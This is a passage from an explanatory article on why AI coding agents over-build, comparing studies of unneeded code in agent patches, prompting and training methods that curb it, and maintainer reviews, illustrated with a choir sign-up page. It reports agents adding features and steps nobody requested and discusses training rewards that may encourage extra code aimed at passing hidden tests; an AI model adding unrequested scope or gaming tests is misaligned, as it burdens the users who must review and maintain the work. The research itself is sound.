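
| Block | Tests after undoing it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A check on the input's type | Pass | Unneeded |
| The fix for empty strings | Fail | Needed |
| A renamed variable | Pass | Unneeded |
| A line that logs a debugging message | Pass | Unneeded |

The patch's score is the number of needed blocks divided by the total number of blocks, here 1/4. Goel and colleagues calculated this score for 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Of these runs, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. They scored the developers' patches the same way.

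On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developer outside test files. For blocks of code, leaving out documentation, comments and formatting, the ratio was 0.86, slightly less than the developer changed. The ratio was 2.33 for lines when test files were included, but SWE-bench stores developers' tests separately from their fixes, so that figure compares the agent's code and tests with the developer's code alone.

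On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, left significantly more. On DeepSWE, the averages were 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

The 11% understates how often a block is unneeded because many patches have only one block of code, which always counts as needed since undoing it brings the bug back. Among patches with at least two blocks, about a quarter of the blocks were unneeded, for both agents and developers. Counting every block equally gives a similar result for agents, with 3,987 of roughly 15,200 blocks unneeded.

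### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and colleagues found bloat where Goel and colleagues mostly didn't, partly because a patch can be wordy without containing anything unneeded. If an agent writes a ten-line loop where one line would do, undoing the loop makes a test fail, so the whole loop counts as needed. The undoing method therefore can't detect verbose code, which was one of the two most common causes of length in Wang and colleagues' data. Changes to tests can't explain the different findings, because Wang and colleagues had already removed them.

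The studies also calculated their figures differently. The bloat ratio includes comments inside Python files, while Goel and colleagues' figures for code exclude them. Goel and colleagues got their ratio of 0.86 by dividing each model's total lines of code by the developers' total, which gives tiny fixes little weight, whereas the bloat ratio is an average over tasks.

The models and harnesses also differed. Length may have stopped rising with release date. In Goel and colleagues' data, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 1.15 lines of code for every line the developers changed, while the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 0.81. Three successive versions of Gemini Flash stayed between 1.32 and 1.36.

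Undoing one block at a time can also miss surplus architecture, because it only finds code that could be deleted, not code that could be replaced with something simpler. Suppose the choir page has a bug in its sign-up function, and the agent fixes it by adding a storage layer and, in a separate block, a call to it from the function. Undoing only the layer leaves the function calling something that doesn't exist, and undoing only the call brings back the old bug. Both blocks therefore count as needed, even if changing one line of the original function would have fixed the bug.

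So the share of unneeded blocks can be too low as well as too high, and isn't a true upper bound on excess.

### What the unneeded code does

Goel and colleagues also sorted the extra edits by type. They counted all changes to tests as extra, along with anything else the patch did not need. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation and 5% comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are to add features, 58% were code.

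The added tests caught 68% of the small bugs planted in the patched code, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. But in patches that had unneeded code and also edited tests, 38% of the test blocks referred to names that appeared only in the unneeded code, so a reviewer who rejected that code would have to remove those tests too.

Little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. Agents wrote only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks while exploring or reproducing the problem, and 83% while writing the fix. Stopping when their own tests first passed wouldn't have helped much, because where agents kept editing after that point, the patch already contained nearly all of its final code blocks.

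To find out what the unneeded blocks did, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the changed code with various inputs. They gave the model the bug report and the block, but not the hidden tests or the developer's patch. They ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developer's version.

Of the 3,559 blocks that could be checked, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on an unusual input. For 36% of the blocks, the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch, so the block probably did something useful that the tests had missed. For 45%, the developer's version behaved like the patch without the block, so the agent had changed something that the developer left alone. For another 8%, the results were mixed or the developer's version matched neither. The remaining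 11% made no detectable difference.

These results allow stricter and looser definitions of a needed block, and the comparison with developers depends on which definition applies.

| A block is needed if undoing it ... | Needed, agents | Needed, developers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 points |
| makes a test fail, or removes behaviour found in the developer's version | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 points |
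| makes a test fail, or changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 points |

The second definition, Goel and colleagues' stricter check, reclassified 84% of the developers' apparently unneeded blocks as needed, but only 35% of the agents'. By this check, 12 of the 18 models left more unneeded code than developers did, and none left less.

Part of that reversal is real, because agents often changed behaviour that the developer had left alone. But the check's design also favours developers. It uses the developer's patch as the standard, so any block of that patch that changes behaviour automatically counts as needed, while an agent's block has to match the developer's choices. If both handle a case that the bug report never mentioned, but handle it differently, only the developer's code counts as needed.

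The evidence suggests that agents and developers write similar amounts of code that the tests don't require, but more of the agents' code does something the developer chose not to do. A reviewer can't skip such code. Suppose an agent fixes the choir's 40-member limit and also makes the page ignore repeated names. The tests still pass, but if two singers are called Anna Smith, the second can't get a place.

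Goel and colleagues have not yet had people judge the flagged blocks. Instead, they checked whether the blocks lay outside every function the developer had changed, and 43% did. The method picked out such code better than block size did, but that doesn't establish that a reviewer would want the code removed.

### Models that solve more tasks

On SWE-bench Verified, there was almost no correlation (−0.10) between the share of tasks a model solved and the share of its code that was needed. If training rewards encourage additions that might help pass a test, as the second explanation holds, we might have expected the models that solved the most tasks to also leave the most unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Claude left 0.34.

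On DeepSWE, the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more of these longer tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. It was still −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model had solved. The table shows four of the 17 models.

| Model | DeepSWE tasks solved | Unneeded code blocks, average per patch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68% | 27% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68% | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 66% | 18% |
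| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 13% |

This fits the rewards explanation but only weakly supports it. Several of the 17 models come from the same company and probably share training methods, so they aren't 17 independent cases. An unneeded block also can't be the reason its own patch passed, though a general habit of adding checks could still raise the resolve rate if one check in twenty was needed to pass a hidden test. Kimi K3 does well on these tasks without leaving more unneeded code than developers do.

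The harness made little difference. When three of the models worked on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code instead of Copilot CLI, the share of each model's code that was needed changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. The earlier experiment with planners and testers found much larger effects. The effect may be smaller here because Copilot CLI and Claude Code are both commercial products for the same kind of work and may give their models similar instructions.

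### Trimming a finished patch

A harness could also remove unneeded code after the agent finishes, but it wouldn't have the benchmark's hidden tests to check against. Goel and colleagues tried two approaches on SWE-bench Verified. In a self-audit, a model has to justify every block of a finished patch, usually its own, and the harness drops any block the model can't justify. In pruning, the harness undoes each block in turn and leaves it out if the available tests still pass. The table uses the stricter check to decide which blocks were unneeded.

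| Method | Share of unneeded blocks removed | Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches still passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 36% | 66% | 98% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 67% | 40% | 87% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 67% | 46% | 89% |

Pruning finds more of the excess, but more than half of what it removes is needed. It breaks about one patch in nine, even with both sets of tests. Most of the needed blocks it removes do things that neither set of tests checks, so pruning could delete the choir's password, just as a penalty per line could. It also worked on only 2,495 of the 6,724 patches, mainly because many runs had no test command that the harness could run separately.

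The self-audit is safer. Among blocks that the tests didn't need, models dropped 41% of those that changed behaviour the developer had left alone, compared with 15% of those that behaved like the developer's version. The audit gave the models no new facts about the project, yet they could recognise some of the excess once they were made to look. Missing context was therefore probably not the main reason they had added the blocks they correctly dropped.

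Luo and colleagues, who compared the 28 systems, trained a separate, fairly small open model to shorten finished patches. Their tool, RECAP, gives this model the bug report, the relevant code and the agent's patch. RECAP can restructure code as well as delete lines. In one case, an agent had handled four connection settings with four nearly identical `if` statements, and RECAP replaced them with one loop.

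Most of the 5,540 training examples started with a concise developer patch, which a language model then padded or rewrote at length. The small model first learned to turn the long version back into the short one. At that stage it cut too much, reducing the average number of solved tasks from 325 to 276 out of 500 when applied to the output of four agent systems. A second round of training taught it to prefer the developer's patch to its own longer attempts, which raised the average to 332.

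With that training, RECAP took the four systems from changing 242% more lines than developers, on average, to changing 4% more. Some of the reduction probably came from dropping test and reproduction files, which these totals include. RECAP also broke 93 of the 1,300 patches that had worked (about 7%) and fixed 121 that hadn't.

With a safer setting that keeps the rewritten patch only if it passes the tests, each system solved 23–42 more tasks than before. But these were the benchmark's own tests, which someone using an agent on a real project wouldn't have. RECAP also learns what a concise patch looks like from developers' work on established projects, and its input doesn't include how many people will use the program or for how long.

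### What maintainers reject

Project maintainers can recognise excess that tests can't detect. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 agent patches. The patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they weren't told which patches came from people.

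The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests.

We can't tell how many of these refusals were about unneeded additions. Maintainers could choose between three main reasons: the patch didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Poor quality included wordy code, bad style and departures from the project's standards. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models, but any of these problems could be the cause. METR also removed stray debugging files before the review, so the maintainers never saw some of the clutter. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors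 normally have.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 made by people. The agent's first versions typically added 48 lines, and the humans' added 24. In a smaller sample, 40% of the agent's pull requests did more than one job, compared with 12% of the humans', and the second job was often writing tests. Maintainers accepted 84% of the agent's pull requests and 91% of the humans'. Of the 92 agent pull requests they rejected, only three were too large and one was unnecessarily complex.

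*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto et al., 2026) examined 545 rejected pull requests from five agents and 109 from people. Reviewers gave no reason for rejecting 69% of the agents' pull requests. They rejected eight of the other 169 for being too large and one for being too complex. Seven of the eight were from Claude Code. Reviewers gave some feedback on 41 of the rejected pull requests from people, and rejected none of those for size. But if people's pull requests were rejected for size as often as the agents', a sample of 41 would still contain no such case about one time in seven.

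*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 24 of 600 rejected agent pull requests (4%) as unwanted features. The category includes excessive or unnecessary changes, but also features that didn't suit the project's goals. Duplicates of existing work were far more common, at 23%.

Maintainers therefore seldom give excess code as their reason for rejecting an agent's work, but they may still see it often. They can ask for cuts before accepting a patch, or accept it with the extra code. Some excess may also never reach them because the person running the agent trimmed the patch before submitting it.

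### New and small projects

The strongest complaints about over-engineering concern new, small projects like the choir page, but nearly all of this evidence comes from changes to established projects. An established codebase already has a database, a layout and tests, so the agent has fewer chances to choose something too big. The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average.

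DeepSWE is the closest of these benchmarks to building something new, because its tasks add whole features. The unneeded share of agents' code rose there from 11% to 20%, but the developers' share also rose, from 14% to 21%. Much of the increase may therefore come from tests that cover less of a large feature, so it doesn't necessarily mean the share would be even higher in an empty folder. On SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of large changes, only about half of the developers' own code was needed to pass the tests.

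Goel and colleagues' method wouldn't work on a new choir page, because each new file counts as a single block. A page written in one file would score 100% whether it had 200 lines or 3,000. Splitting the over-built version into several files wouldn't help much, since the files would depend on each other and removing any of them would probably break the page. There would also be no developer patch to compare the page with. When agents rebuilt whole programs in the earlier study, their versions were mostly shorter than the originals, but the original program and its documentation already defined what to build.

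A fairer test would remove whole components instead of blocks. Researchers could have several agents build the choir page, then remove the job queue and every call to it and reconnect the rest. They would run both versions with 40 sign-ups and let the organiser use each for a while. If the organiser noticed no difference, that choir didn't need the queue.

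## Whether agents build less when told to keep it small

A sentence asking the agent to keep the work small might have saved the choir's organiser from having to remove a job queue. Knowing whether such a sentence works also helps to tell the three explanations apart, because it should prevent over-engineering caused by missing information but might not change a trained habit.

The organiser can either state facts ("40 members, one season") and let the agent work out that the tool should be small, or give an order ("keep it small"). If the agent follows the order, that shows it can build small, but not why it would otherwise have built big, because an order can override a habit as well as fill a gap in the agent's knowledge. Stating only the facts is therefore the better test of the third explanation, but nearly all the experiments use orders.

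### One clause added to a bug fix

The cleanest of these experiments, by Zhu and colleagues, uses planted bugs whose smallest fix is known. Its 400 Python functions average about ten lines and contain one or two bugs each, such as `<=` in place of `<` or a list index that is off by one. The smallest fix changes a single token (one word, number or symbol) in half of the functions, and no more than two lines in any of them.

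The over-editing score is the number of tokens a model changed divided by the length of the longer version of the function, minus the same figure for the smallest fix. If the smallest fix to a 100-token function replaces one token, a model that replaces 21 scores 21/100 − 1/100 = 0.20, meaning it rewrote a fifth of the function beyond what the bug required. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working fixes. In pairs where most of them had a preference, they found the lower-scoring fix easier to review 95% of the time. High-scoring fixes aren't always wasteful. Of 100 checked by hand, 79 contained unneeded edits, 17 were reasonable alternatives and 4 were unclear.

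Each model got every function twice, once with a request ending "Fix and complete my function" and once with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added. Across 50 model settings, the extra clause cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. The excess fell in every setting, and the share of working fixes rose slightly, from 81.5% to 83.7%.

About two-thirds of the excess remained. The habit may be hard to change through instructions, but the clause is also vague, and Zhu and colleagues got much better results with more specific wording on one open model, Qwen3-14B.

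| Added to the request | Average excess | Working fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

The three-line limit removed 80% of the excess. The differences in working fixes are too small to mean much. At least for this model, a precise instruction eliminated most of the excess that remained with the vague clause.

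Missing information can't be the whole explanation either, because the models all received the same requests and still differed. Without the clause, their average excess ranged from 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.44 for GPT-5. Even with the clause, GPT-5.5 (0.16) had about twice the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 without it (0.07). Those gaps must come from the models themselves. More reasoning reduced the excess in some models and increased it in others, and within one family of open models the larger versions didn't consistently have less excess.

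Zhu and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 label the 530 most excessive working fixes from five models, allowing several labels for each. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, about 63% solved the task from scratch instead of repairing the existing code, about 35% changed what the function returned or did, and about 24% added polish such as extra plot labels. In one fix that changed what the function did, GPT-5.5 made it write its processor readings as a single block instead of one per line, as required.

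Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if the task were to deliver robust code. The request may have encouraged this by asking the model to "complete" a function that is finished except for a bug. Both versions of the request contain that word, so it doesn't explain the effect of the clause, but it could have increased the excess in both.

### Training restraint into the model

An instruction to keep edits small has to be included in every request or context file, so Zhu and colleagues also tried training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller edits. They compared four training methods using 4,141 programs with planted bugs. They tested the model on the same kinds of bugs and on 20 new kinds, and gave it a general coding test on which it had scored 32.6% before training.

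| Training method | Familiar bugs fixed | New bugs fixed | Excess on new bugs | General coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the smallest fix | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Copy the model's own smallest working fixes | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Prefer its smallest working fix to its largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

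The first method, ordinary supervised fine-tuning, mostly taught the model to reverse the bugs it had seen. The trained model fixed fewer than half of the new kinds of bug and lost much of its general coding ability. Reinforcement learning, which scored the model's own attempts, generalised best. A failed fix scored −0.2 and a working fix scored 0.1 minus its excess, so a working fix with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a failed one.

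When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only correctness, the excess on new bugs was 0.189, almost four times as high. The training programs were the same, so the reward caused the difference. That supports the second explanation, although only for one small model and very short programs. The smaller edits also carried over to real bugs in Java, which wasn't in this training. The average edit shrank from 51.9 to 35.3 tokens, while the share of bugs fixed stayed at about 7%.

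Supervised fine-tuning may have done badly partly because the planted bugs were so uniform. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) got better results by modifying fine-tuning and using 1,535 pairs of buggy and corrected solutions to programming problems. Their method gives extra weight to the parts of the corrected program that already appear in the buggy one, so that the model learns to copy by default. On two sets of Java bugs, models trained this way fixed up to 65.6% more bugs on the first attempt than those trained with ordinary fine-tuning, with edits up to 32.6% smaller. Those are the best cases among three small models. The method also changes the order of the training examples and what the model learns to predict, so the weighting may not account for all of the improvement.

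One of the Java bugs is fixed by replacing `break` with `continue`, so that a loop skips one item instead of stopping. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model made that change but also added a check for empty values, while with PAFT it changed only the one word. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning with a reward that takes the edit into account.

Rewards like these need a smallest correct answer to compare the agent's work with. A new choir page doesn't have one, so a developer can't easily use such rewards to train an agent to build less there.

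### Ponytail's benchmark

For new features, the best-known attempt is Ponytail, a set of instructions for making a coding agent behave like "the laziest senior dev in the room". It came out in June 2026 and collected more than 82,000 stars on GitHub within months, according to InfoQ's *Ponytail Agent Skill Corrects Its Own Benchmark After Contributor Challenge*. Before writing any code, the agent has to consider whether the feature needs to exist and whether the project, the programming language, the browser or an installed library already provides it. For example, an agent asked for a date picker should use the browser's built-in one, which takes a single line of code.

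Ponytail's author first claimed that it reduced code by 80–94%. Colin Eberhardt, chief technology officer of Scott Logic, reran the benchmark with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The benchmark had five small tasks, such as checking an email address or adding up a column in a spreadsheet file. It counted every line of code in the reply, including the alternative solutions that the model often offered when it had no instructions.

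| Instructions | Average lines |
|---|---|
| None | 108 |
| Give one example and no commentary | 16 |
| The same, plus "Follow YAGNI principles" | 10.4 |
| Ponytail | 8.25 |
| One example, plus "Follow YAGNI principles, and one-liner solutions" | 6.9 |

Asking for a single example removed 92 of the roughly 100 lines that Ponytail had appeared to save. Ponytail still produced about half as much code as the 16-line version, but the seven words Eberhardt added to the prompt cut the code slightly further than Ponytail's 100 or so lines of rules.

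The author responded with a fairer benchmark, in which Claude Code added 12 features to a real web application. InfoQ reports that the average reduction in code fell to about 54%. It was close to zero where the agent already wrote little and reached 94% where it over-built. Runs also cost about 20% less. If an instruction can remove half the code from ordinary features, much of the excess must be default behavior that agents can drop.

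In the new benchmark, an agent told only to write one-liners left out a safety guard that it kept when following Ponytail's rules. Those rules exempt security, accessibility, checks on outside input and error handling that prevents data loss, while Eberhardt's seven-word instruction has no exemptions. Every version in Eberhardt's comparison passed the correctness tests, but the five tiny tasks gave the agent little opportunity to leave out anything important.

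Even with the exemptions, some of the missing code may have been useful. *Does writing less code cost you quality?* compares Claude Opus 4.8 with and without Ponytail on 12 tasks. Ponytail halved both the code and the cost of generating it, but two judges who didn't know which version was which scored its work about one point lower out of ten. Scores fell most for robustness and readiness for production, and hardly changed for readability. On data-processing and command-line tasks, the shorter programs missed unusual cases. A choir doesn't need everything that makes software ready for production, but its page still has to handle unusual names.

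The lazy persona probably matters less than the rules. In *Taming the Genie*, Beck tested a model with an instruction to act like Kent Beck, an instruction to compose small classes, both, or neither. The persona improved the tests and names, but only the explicit instruction to compose small classes changed the main structural decisions. This was one programmer's experiment, but it fits Eberhardt's finding that naming the YAGNI rule achieved most of what Ponytail did.

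### Restraint over a longer project

In all of these tests, the agent does one task and stops. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write 36 programs and then extend them as new requirements arrive, for a total of 196 stages. One program starts as a search tool for Python files and later has to handle other languages. At each stage the agent sees its earlier code but not the earlier conversation, so it has to build on the code it already wrote.

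Orlanski and colleagues tracked two faults. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that is in tangled functions, and verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. The researchers compared a plain request with one that listed wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid, and with one that required a written plan before any code.

The list of patterns helped a lot at the start. With GPT-5.5, average erosion over the whole run fell from 49% to 21% and verbosity from 32% to 21%. But the code still got worse from stage to stage about as fast as before. Of the three models tested with this list, only GPT-5.4 produced code that improved between the first stage and the last.

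The instructions may also have made the programs less reliable. GPT-5.5 passed every test in 14.8% of stages with the plain request and 9.2% with the list. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 10.7% to 9.2%, and GPT-5.3 Codex's did not change. A stage counts as passed only if all the earlier features still work, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. The figures for the plain request come from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the drop.

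Chapados and colleagues had more success giving agents feedback during the work. They used nearly the same set of programs but different models. After each turn in which an agent changed code, their harness sent it either a general reminder or one that also named every changed function with more than six independent paths.

The reminder helped some models more than others. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it lowered erosion by 38 percentage points compared with no message, and naming the functions lowered it by only another 4.5 points. For GPT-6 Luna, most of the improvement came from naming the functions. When the messages named them, average erosion stayed at 2.2% or less at every stage, so the decline that Orlanski and colleagues had observed didn't appear. Chapados and colleagues found no clear effect on correctness in any single model, though one of their analyses suggests a small loss when the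 messages also covered gaps in the agent's tests.

So a model that ignores a general instruction may still follow a specific one. That weakens the case that over-engineering is an unbreakable habit, but someone has to decide what to measure, and agents will then work towards that measure. Most of the improvement came from splitting long functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged functions with a single caller back into that caller, only 8–18% of the difference remained for three of the four models. The total number of branches in those models' code fell by 14–21%, so some of the code became simpler. But a choir page with a job queue, a cache and a role system would still get no warning if each function was short.

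### Orders that add structure

A user can also ask for too much. An organiser with a friend in software might paste in a professional template that requires separate layers and a particular database library. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) measured how such requirements affect an agent's work. They had agents build the same web service, with 19 operations for things like articles and comments, and ran the same external tests on every version.

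At the loosest level, the request specified only the web framework. Stricter levels added as many as three requirements: a four-layer architecture, a specific database, and a library that lets the program treat database rows as objects. For the eight combinations of model and harness that did reasonably well at the loosest level, the share of checks passed was an average of 30 percentage points lower at the strictest level, with drops ranging from 14 to 46 points.

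This doesn't mean that agents ignore constraints, because a program with a real database has more ways to fail than one that can store its data in any way, and mistakes in handling data were the leading cause of failure. The decline was also uneven, with GPT-5.2 passing 78% of the checks at the loosest level, 27% at the third and 48% at the strictest. The models are now fairly old, and the harnesses were open research tools, not the commercial products that most people use.

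Asking for professional structure can make a small program less likely to work, so the extra layers would burden the choir organiser even before anyone had to maintain them. The agents also did better in minimal frameworks such as Flask than in ones with many conventions, such as Django. If they mainly reproduced large professional codebases, they should have handled layers and database libraries well. This result, like the short rebuilds of whole programs, is evidence against the strongest form of the training-text explanation.

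Dente and colleagues didn't test instructions to leave things out. An instruction like "Use one file and SQLite" is also a constraint, but it removes work, so there is no reason to expect the same decline.

### What Anthropic tells its users

Anthropic's general prompting guide contains the most detailed published instructions against over-engineering. They tell the model not to add features, tidy nearby code or make a simple feature configurable unless the user asks. They also tell it not to create helper functions for one-time operations or design for hypothetical future needs. The instructions end by defining the right amount of complexity as "the minimum needed for the current task."

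The wording on protective code is more careful than an order to write one-liners. The model should leave out error handling for situations that can't occur but still check input from users and outside services. On the choir page, the model would keep the check on the sign-up form and drop checks between the program's own functions. The wording doesn't mention access control, so the password would stay only if the model considered it "clearly necessary".

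Anthropic doesn't publish figures for how much excess this wording removes. It recommends the wording for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, even though Opus 4.6 had the lowest excess of all the models in the plain version of Zhu and colleagues' bug-fixing test. A model that repairs a ten-line function neatly may still add a plug-in layer to a new program, so results on bug fixes are a poor guide to how it will behave when starting a project from scratch.

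For later models, Anthropic relies more on short instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model can add steps nobody requested, and suggests telling it to deliver what the user asked for "at the scope intended". If the model sees a better approach, it should mention it in a sentence and continue with the original task. The guide advises users to delete old instructions that tell the model to double-check its work, because Opus 5 already does so and the instructions make it check too much. Some excess work may come from instructions that users wrote for an earlier model and forgot to remove.

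In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had also removed more than 80% of the system prompt in its own harness, Claude Code, for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Fixed rules had been wrong for some requests, and they sometimes conflicted, so that a single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Anthropic now prefers to let the model judge from the surrounding code. It doesn't say whether its evaluations measure unneeded code, so the result shows that the models can write working programs without the removed rules, but not whether they build more than the user needs.

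The choir's folder is empty, so the agent has no existing code to judge from, but the organiser can tell it what the project is for. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 recommends giving the reason along with the request, including who the work is for and what it should make possible. This approach states facts and relies on the model to draw the conclusion, which the experiments have mostly not tested.

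### Stating only the size of the project

No published experiment seems to change only the stated size of a project and measure how much an agent builds. *ParanoiaEval* has the right design, because it uses pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact, but each fact concerns one precaution rather than the scale of the whole project. Amplifying reworded its requests for tools in several ways but did not vary the stated scale.

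A larger study by Armature comes close in one respect. According to Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), Armature ran 16,893 sessions with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor and published 5,292 of them. The requests imitated four kinds of user. The casual user described a symptom, such as failing payments, and the junior engineer named the desired result. The senior engineer gave detailed requirements, and the enterprise engineer added language about compliance and purchasing.

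These users differ in expertise and vocabulary as well as in the likely size of their project, so any difference between them would be hard to interpret. Armature also recorded which company's product the agent chose, not how much it built. And it sells services that help toolmakers get chosen by agents, so it benefits if companies believe these choices can be influenced. However, agents did choose Cloudflare's file storage more often when the simulated user objected to the cost. A stated concern about money can evidently change a design decision, at least when the user complains.

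Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (August 2026) points the other way. In it, the developer Jochen Lillich describes a side project called Greenhouse, an interactive website that connects to the streaming service Twitch. The agent proposed a follow-up task to make the connection more resilient, and Lillich approved it without understanding the description. The first attempt took hours, and a separate agent review found it too flawed to save. The second produced a large amount of tested code, including a way to recover if the application failed to store an access token that Twitch had issued.

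Lillich then asked whether the everyday benefit justified the upkeep, and the answer was clearly no. When asked what had gone wrong, the model attributed the problem to its use of terms from distributed systems (programs spread over many machines). Lillich adds that the model had the information that the site wasn't safety-critical but didn't use it to limit the design.

If that is right, the agent had the relevant fact and didn't use it. But a model's explanation of its earlier work may sound plausible and still be wrong. Lillich had also approved a task whose stated purpose was resilience, so the agent was partly following the ticket. It may be more telling that the model recognised the excess as soon as Lillich asked about it, much as models in the self-audit could identify some of their own unneeded code.

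A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could start every run in an empty folder with the same model, harness and basic request: "Please build a sign-up page for our singers." The request should avoid the word "choir" because it already suggests a small group. Each version of the request would add a different sentence.

| Version | Added to the request |
|---|---|
| Bare | Nothing |
| Small | "We have 40 members and 1 organiser, and need it for 1 year." |
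| Large | "We have 40,000 members and 600 organisers, and need it for 10 years." |
| Unrelated | "We rehearse on Tuesdays and are singing Fauré at Christmas." |
| Order | "Keep it small." |
| Small plus order | Both sentences |

The small and large versions differ only in their numbers, so any difference between the resulting programs must come from the stated scale or from chance. The large version is needed to tell whether an agent adjusts to scale or always builds little. An agent that builds the same modest page for 40 people and for 40,000 would under-build for the federation. The unrelated sentence tests whether any extra detail changes the design, perhaps by making the request sound more personal.

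Before the runs, the researchers would list the parts that 40 singers don't need, such as the queue, cache, role system and plug-in layer. They would also list what the singers do need, including the password. People who don't know which request produced which program would then check each program against both lists. They should also count the programs the organiser would have to keep running, which line counts don't measure.

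The earlier arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many runs this would take. With its invented starting beliefs, an agent would build something too big in 80% of bare runs. After reading "40 members", it would do so in 62% of runs if it gave the words little weight and in 11% if it gave them full weight. Fifty runs of each version would easily distinguish 62% from 11%, because the agent would build about 31 oversized pages at the first rate and about 6 at the second. Distinguishing 80% from 62% would take roughly 100 runs of each version.

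If the small version has little effect but "Keep it small" works, the agent can build a small page, but the numbers alone don't lead it to do so. If the agent still builds too much with both sentences, the researchers could repeat the test with a much shorter system prompt to see whether training or the harness is responsible.

The second list could matter just as much to the organiser. An agent told to "keep it small" might leave out the password along with the queue, just as the one-liner prompt removed Ponytail's safety guard. Telling the agent that the group has 40 members gives it no reason to leave their phone numbers unprotected.

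## What an agent can infer about a project before asking

The number of members is one of several facts that determine how much to build, and users seldom state more than one or two of them. An agent can estimate some of the others from the wording of the request, the files in the folder and any records the harness keeps of earlier sessions.

### Facts and clues

| Fact | What it changes | Useful clues | How they can mislead |
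|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether one program and one database are enough | Rows already in the database; numbers in the request | A trial with 40 people can come before a launch to 40,000 |
| Sensitivity of the data | Passwords and access rules | The fields on the form | People can type medical details into a box labelled "notes" |
| Cost of failure | Retries, backups and alerts | What the program does, such as moving money | A reminder may be for a rehearsal or for medication |
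| Lifetime | Tests, documentation and room for change | Dates in the request; age of the repository | A temporary program can stay in use for years |
| Maintainers | How many programs and unfamiliar tools are bearable | Contributors in the commit history | A whole team may share one account |
| Budget | Paid services | The hosting plan; paid services already in use | Companies also try things out on free plans |
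| Where it runs | The type of database; whether background programs are possible | Deployment files | The files may be left over from a template |

Nobody seems to have measured how well these clues predict what a project needs, so ranking them is a matter of judgement. Records of real use are probably the strongest clues. If the choir's member table has 43 rows after a year, the choir is small, whatever the surrounding code looks like. An agent can count the rows without reading anyone's details. A number in the request is nearly as good, though it may describe only a trial.

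Some clues about a project have become weaker since agents started writing code. Ten thousand lines used to mean somebody had spent months on it, but an agent can now write that much in an afternoon. A test suite used to suggest a professional team, but agents often add tests nobody requested. A long history is harder to produce by accident, so three years of regular commits suggest that somebody still needs the program.

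A repository's star count is informative only when it is high. Thousands of stars suggest many users, but fewer than ten means little, because most repositories where people use agents have that few.

Deployment files, which configure how a host runs the program, are good evidence of where it runs but poor evidence of how many people use it, because a starter template may include settings for a cluster of servers that nobody ever switched on. Dependencies, or outside libraries, are better evidence of what is at stake. A payment library suggests that the program handles money, though somebody may have installed it and never used it.

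Earlier sessions can supply preferences that the current request leaves out. *TOM-SWE* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a web scraper and has a favourite library, which only past conversations would reveal. Its design adds a second agent that records the user's intent and coding preferences from each past session for the coding agent to consult. Preferences probably carry over between projects better than scale does, since someone who built a payroll system last month may want a choir page today.

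### The choir page, clue by clue

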